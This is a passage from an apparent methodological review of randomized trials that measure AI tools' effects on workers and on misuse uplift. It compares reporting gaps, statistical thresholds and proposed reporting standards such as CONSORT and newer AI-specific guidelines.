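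Those counts matter most when researchers divide participants into groups. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), presents the patent-lawyer trial as a warning to young workers. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the paper, reports that senior lawyers who had used AI did 0.45 standard deviations better on the final review, which was done without AI, while juniors showed no average gain. According to the same summary, only 24 juniors took that review, seven of them in the control arm.

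With one score per lawyer and no adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for a comparison of 17 people with seven extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The estimated average gain of zero among juniors is therefore compatible with a true gain as large as the seniors', or with an equally large loss. A reader who knows only that 133 lawyers took part would think the estimate much more precise than it is.

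Planned subgroups are hard to verify without a dated plan. Becker and colleagues write that they thought of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown *a priori*, and they warn that the trial was too small to test them properly. To test one of these, the developers' familiarity with their projects, they used two ratings and set the cutoff between high and low on each to make the groups roughly equal in size. This method is reasonable, but it means they chose the cutoffs after seeing the ratings.

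The reports cover harms better than one might expect, because several teams set out to measure an unwanted effect on the person using the AI. Harms to colleagues get less attention. Michels and colleagues describe data that Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams, collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. The data aren't from a randomized trial, so they can't show that AI caused the increase, but they suggest which harms a trial of coding tools should count.

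### How far ten cases can go

The table includes studies that are well known or illustrate a particular problem, so its three unregistered studies out of eight can't be used to estimate how often AI experiments go unregistered. An estimate would require a systematic sample and people to check every paper and supplement against the same list. In education, the review by Lawson and colleagues comes close to this for one item, the description of the lessons.

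Using AI to read the reports is risky. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on medical trials, using the 2010 version of the checklist. GPT-4o scored 0.521 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, and the study concluded that the models could not reliably detect omissions, which is the most important task in an audit. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them first.

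An audit also can't rely on other people's summaries. In METR's second trial, the estimate for the original developers went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less, but Michels and colleagues write that it was essentially unchanged.

### Field, publisher and sponsor

The wet-lab and clinic reports are among the most complete, which suggests that the habits of medical research help. But those habits don't guarantee a complete report. The wet-lab team claimed to satisfy CONSORT 2025 and still left out harms.

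The omissions don't correspond neatly to journal publication or sponsorship. The wet-lab report is a preprint, while the Copilot paper appeared in *Management Science* without giving its exclusions by arm. An industry body helped pay for the wet-lab trial, and four of the researchers on the loneliness trial worked at OpenAI, but METR, a nonprofit, didn't mention a registration.

The type of document may matter more. Four of the ten "No" cells are for Anthropic's virology trial, which appears in a system card alongside many other tests. OpenAI published its 2024 study as a separate report, with much more detail about the method. But both are misuse studies by AI companies, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of format, security and commercial interest.

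### What the people who run these studies report

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems that their 16 interviewees described into nine kinds, and rated how much each one stems from the nature of language models. Models that change during a study got the highest rating, because trials of other products offer little precedent. Contamination got the middle rating, because medical researchers know the problem but their usual defences are inadequate here. Poor documentation was among the problems with the lowest rating, because existing remedies still largely work, although secrecy can prevent researchers from using them.

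The interviews also suggest that so many reports describe the AI version only in part because researchers outside the AI companies often cannot see when a provider changes a model, its safety filters or its standing instructions. Some of the missing information was therefore never available to them. The risk of an unseen change grows with the length of the study, so it is much lower for a one-hour writing task than for a three-month trial with lawyers.

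Contamination involves a similar tradeoff. Long studies in real workplaces and classrooms reveal more about ordinary use, but they give the control arm more chances to use AI or learn techniques from colleagues. Paying participants for good results makes their effort more realistic, but it can worsen contamination by giving the control arm a reason to cheat.

A comparison of published reports cannot include studies that go unpublished. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. The true share may be higher, because Paskov and colleagues began their search for interviewees with published studies and then asked for further names. One interviewee suggested that researchers secure the right to publish in their contracts, though whether they can depends on how much the company needs them.

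Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their framework because the problems their interviewees raised concerned what to measure, how to isolate the effect of AI and how far the results apply. Yet registration and primary outcomes are among the least well reported items in the table. The interviewees either considered these problems solved or didn't see them as problems.

This evidence has limits. Hong and Roberts-Gaal co-wrote both the wet-lab paper and the interview study, so the two are not fully independent. RAND published a March version of the interview study, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), as a working paper that might not have gone through peer review. The interview study's participant numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 (30%), but they give the participation rate as 32.08%, which is 17 out of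 53. Perhaps one person agreed and then dropped out.

### Omissions that could reverse a conclusion

A missing number is most serious when a plausible value for it would change the answer. METR's report on its first trial leaves out one such number, which is how many of the 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped were no-AI tasks.

The other counts hint that the 24 dropped tasks were mostly no-AI tasks. Adding the unfinished tasks to the analysed ones gives 142 AI-allowed tasks and 117 no-AI tasks. If all 24 dropped tasks were no-AI tasks, the original split would have been 142 to 141, almost exactly the even split expected from a fair coin. This is weak evidence, however, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 142 to 117 about one time in eight.

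The 11 tasks that developers dropped as too hard could change the trial's conclusion if they were all no-AI tasks. If the developers had finished them and taken about 24% longer than on comparable no-AI tasks, the confidence interval for the slowdown in METR's equation would have reached zero. The trial would then have found no clear effect, instead of finding that AI slowed these developers down. A task that somebody gives up as too hard could easily overrun by that much. Reducing the 19% estimate itself to zero is much less plausible, because the 11 tasks would have had to take nearly seven times as long as comparable ones.

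Becker and colleagues' review of the dropped tasks counts against this scenario. Developers who left no tasks unfinished were also slowed by 21%, though that check covers the 13 unfinished tasks, not the 24 that developers dropped on purpose.

### Omissions that limit reuse

In the Turkish school trial, Bastani and colleagues identify the model only as GPT-4. Both AI arms used it, and the control arm had no AI, so knowing the exact version would not change how the three arms compared. But without the exact version, another team could not rebuild the same chatbot, or tell whether a different result came from the pupils or from a better model.

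Missing details about the AI can be more serious in other trials, for example if a provider updates the model for only some participants, or if readers of a misuse study cannot tell whether the safeguards were on.

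## Proposals for a reporting standard, and the objections

Researchers could fill many of these gaps in a sentence or two each, and several groups have proposed standards that would require them to. Some want AI researchers to use medicine's reporting rules, and others have written new ones. One group doubts that misuse studies should test hypotheses at all.

### Borrowing medicine's rules

Shen Zhou Hong, the first author of the Boston wet-lab trial, argues that AI researchers should use medicine's standards now and adapt them later. Uplift studies, like drug trials, inform official decisions about products that could hurt people, and medical researchers have spent decades learning how a badly reported trial can mislead.

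Hong recommends CONSORT for the final report, SPIRIT for the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and ICH E9 for the statistics. ICH E9 is guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation on matters such as which participants belong in each analysis. An addendum explains how to define an estimand, the precise effect a trial aims to estimate. In the Copilot experiments, for example, the effect of being offered the tool and the effect of using it are different estimands, and authors need to state which one they mean.

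Authors can misjudge whether their report meets a standard, so someone else should check. For example, Hong's team claimed that its report satisfied CONSORT 2025, but the report left out harms.

### Thirty-three guidelines for AI trials

Kelly and colleagues (2026) think medicine's reporting rules leave too much out, as they explain in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of medical AI, adds 14 items on matters such as algorithm versions and updates, but Kelly and colleagues object that it still assumes a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same.

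The 33 guidelines cover how to design and analyse a trial as well as how to report it. They are based on five principles, four of them from a framework that social scientists already use. The table pairs each principle with a case where the answer is doubtful.

| Principle | Question | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure what the researchers claim? | Lines of code as a measure of productivity |
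| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | The patent-lawyer trial, where 42 of 133 people did not finish |
| External validity | To whom does the result apply? | METR's trials, which leave out developers who refuse to work without AI |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how certain? | The comparison of 17 junior lawyers with seven others |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check and repeat the work? | Anthropic's unexplained "±" |

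Several guidelines concern AI literacy, meaning people's skill and experience with AI tools. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to measure it before assigning participants to arms. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they also want researchers to randomize separately within each level of literacy and expertise, so that the arms get a similar mix. The wet-lab trial conducted its "baseline" surveys too late to randomize this way.

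To compare subgroups, researchers would name the groups in advance and use an interaction test. According to the guidelines, this test takes about four times the sample needed to detect an average effect, which is enough only if the difference between the groups is as large as that effect.

To limit contamination, researchers would block or log AI use and decide in advance what counts as following the assignment. Where people are likely to share what they learn from AI, researchers would randomize whole teams or classes. The main analysis would still be intention-to-treat.

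None of the 33 guidelines is specifically about model versions, although Kelly and colleagues criticise older frameworks for neglecting them. When they discuss internal validity, they recommend keeping the version fixed, and they list silent updates among the threats to a trial. One guideline, on robustness checks, includes changes to the AI during the study. A researcher who used only the numbered list could easily overlook model versions.

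The proposal would also make the strength of a claim depend on how far others can check it. At level 1, researchers disclose what they did, including the model version, settings and prompts. At level 2, they share their data, code and materials. At level 3, an outside party confirms that the shared material is complete and that the code runs. At level 4, others rerun the analysis, try different analyses of the same data, or run a new trial.

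These levels suit a trial of an office tool better than a misuse study, whose tasks and transcripts may be too dangerous to share. Because each of the first three levels builds on the one below, a company that let a government institute inspect everything in private would apparently stay at level 1, the same level as a company that let nobody inspect anything. A separate category for private verification would fix this.

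Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is unvalidated. The research community has not systematically reviewed it, and nobody has piloted it or tested whether following it improves research.

### A stricter threshold

A guideline from Kelly and colleagues would require P < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, which would make trials much larger. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues proposed this threshold in *Redefine statistical significance* (2017), where they suggest that psychologists may test ten effects that don't exist for every one that does. With those odds and 80% power, their formula implies that about 38% of results significant at 0.05 are false positives, compared with 6% at 0.005.

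The odds of a real effect may be better for AI tools, because an assistant that can do much of a task by itself probably makes some difference. If AI had an effect in half of the cases tested, the 0.05 threshold would also give about 6%. The case for the stricter threshold therefore depends on how often AI makes no difference.

At 80% power, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 requires about 70% more participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that misuse studies should instead keep the 0.05 threshold and aim for at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The table shows roughly how many participants a trial with two equal arms needs to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is within the range Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for.

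| Threshold (two-sided) | Power | Participants | False positives if AI has no effect | Chance of missing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 196 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 333 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 325 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 496 | 0.5% | 5% |

The second and third rows require almost the same sample size. The 0.005 threshold cuts false positives to a tenth, while the higher power cuts missed effects to a quarter, which is more useful in a study meant to detect danger.

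Researchers who can't recruit more people would lose statistical power under the stricter threshold. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. At that size, the power to detect the same effect falls from about 55% at the 0.05 threshold to 24% at 0.005, so researchers would miss the effect about three times in four.

Benjamin and colleagues might well accept an exception for misuse studies. They agree that the threshold should depend on how harmful a false positive is compared with a false negative, and they present theirs as a standard for evidence, not for policy action. A company could call a result with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive", as they propose, and still add safeguards because of it.

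The strict threshold does suit the opposite claim, that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand. A false positive in such a test means clearing a dangerous model, and a 0.005 threshold would limit that to about one time in 200. The limits matter as much as the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest that a trial should be able to detect. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk in its planning trial was 2.8-fold, so ruling out only a fivefold uplift would not have shown that the risk was acceptable.

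### Description before statistics

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that uplift researchers should stop pursuing statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. It proposes that researchers divide a task into stages, record the mistakes at each one, and give observations of how people use AI as much weight as success rates.

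A pilot included 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. All 10 had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT's o1 model. The task was a common three-day exercise in getting bacteria to produce a protein, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not have revealed either problem. The observations also suggested that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment could be a safeguard.

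The pilot's numbers also show the risk of leaving the main outcome open.

| Definition of success | AI arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and tests confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Someone could use the results from these ten people to argue that AI triples the success rate or that it barely matters. Even the gap in the first row would appear in AI's favour by chance about one time in four if AI made no difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

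Their case depends on the claim that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer from these studies. But AI companies do need one when they decide whether to release a model, and that decision requires knowing how much the model helps people as well as how it helps them. A single study can examine both. Kelly and colleagues also ask for screen recordings, chat logs and interviews, and the wet-lab trial's chat logs helped explain its results.

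### Fitting a result into one sentence

Kelly and colleagues offer a quick test for overclaiming. Authors should be able to state in one sentence the population and task, the AI access they assigned, the estimated effect and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The sentence ends with the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. The table shows examples for a productivity result and a misuse result.

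| Blank | Copilot field experiments | Anthropic's virology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population and task | Developers at Microsoft and Accenture, in their ordinary work | PhD-level experts writing a laboratory protocol; number not given |
| Assigned AI access | An offer of GitHub Copilot | Access to Claude Opus 4.5; random assignment not stated |
| Effect and interval | +4.7% (about −2% to +12%) | 1.97 times the control score; no interval |
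| Outcome | Pull requests | Score on a rubric |
| Comparison | No offer, though ten people in Microsoft's control arm already had access | Internet only |
| Period | The weeks before the control arms had access, which differed by company | Four days |
| Limits | Later coding agents, other employers | Work in a real laboratory |

The 26.1% gain from Copilot is an estimate of the effect of using the tool, so it does not belong in the sentence, which is about the effect of assignment. The estimated effect of assignment is much smaller, covers only two of the three companies, and has a confidence interval that includes zero.

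Anthropic's result leaves more serious blanks in the template. Anthropic does not state that assignment was random, so a reader cannot accept the template's word "caused". Vaccaro and colleagues also list the trial's design and sample size as "Not provided". They found no sample size for four of the nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks in their table, although Anthropic gives a range of 8 to 10 people per group for one of those four.

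The template also needs a blank for how many people were assigned and how many were analysed. Without it, the patent-lawyer team could complete the sentence without mentioning that a third of participants did not finish.

### Cost, design and a changing treatment

A common objection is that good trials, like the one in Boston, are too slow and expensive to keep up with new models. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that nobody can run such a study for every release. They suggest running one or more large trials to find the exact points where AI helps, then building automated tests of those points for later models.

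Vaccaro and colleagues would instead predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift is worrying. Fitting a formula for this requires results from many past trials. The table of public evaluations has at most four uplift ratios for any one task, so a formula fitted to them would predict very little. Two of those four appear to concern the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ratios of 2.1 and 1.5.

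The objection is much weaker against reporting standards than against trials. When a trial ends, its staff already know how many people they assigned and which model those people used, so reporting these details causes no delay.

Critics can also point out that a checklist does not make a design sound. One example is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper sets criteria for who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan must cover and what counts as material uplift. Experts graded the written plans without knowing which group had produced them.

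One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. The researchers treat the improvement as "revisionist uplift", but no group revised its plans without the model, so this comparison cannot separate the model's help from the effect of another day's work. The researchers avoided this problem when they compared first-day plans written with and without the model. Their criteria did not prevent the flaw, but they described the groups clearly enough for readers to notice it. A reporting standard can make such flaws noticeable in the same way.

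The objection specific to AI is that medicine's rules assume a fixed treatment, whereas AI models change. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that these changes strain a basic assumption of randomized trials. Its interviewees' remedies include versioned snapshots (frozen copies of a model) and shared conventions for what control arms may use.

When a provider offers no snapshot, researchers can report the dates of any known changes, as the wet-lab team did when its AI arm gained newer models. They can then describe the result as the effect of a changing product. Such changes can already be reported under CONSORT item 24a.

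### Who has used these standards

Hong's team and Amazon's have both used the standards they favour. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and write that their findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. They also want results to be comparable across studies, which will require other companies to use the same criteria. That may be difficult because, as they note, no model report had satisfied STREAM's criteria.

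Kelly and colleagues expect adoption to be slow. They cite the TOP Guidelines on open science, which a committee proposed in 2015. Thousands of journals and organizations adopted them over the next decade, and a substantially revised version followed in 2025.

### A short list to start with

Researchers can report the easiest items before a full standard exists. Some are already in the *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and the rest are in newer proposals. Most of the information needed is available by the end of any trial.

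| What to report | Where to find it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry link and date | The registry entry | Kelly and colleagues |
| People assigned, treated as intended and analysed in each arm | Enrolment and analysis files | Hopewell and colleagues |
| Losses and exclusions in each arm, with reasons | Staff records | Hopewell and colleagues |
| Model version, settings and prompts | Account records | Kelly and colleagues |
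| AI use in both arms | Usage logs and an exit question | Kelly and colleagues |
| Effects with intervals, and both raw and corrected P values | Analysis output | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| The AI's own score on the task | A few runs without participants | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Common mistakes, and how people used the AI | Observers' notes and chat logs | Romero-Severson and colleagues |

The AI's own score is easy to overlook, although it helped to explain the gain in quality in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.

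Kelly and colleagues are wary of adopting only some of their guidelines, because the guidelines depend on each other and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. This is a good argument about design, since careful analysis cannot fix a bad comparison, but it is less convincing about reporting. Readers would benefit from knowing how many patent lawyers were lost from each arm, no matter what else the report left out.

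In misuse studies, the prompts and the description of mistakes may have to stay confidential. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a secure registry, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before a study begins. A company could deposit the sensitive details there and publish the counts.
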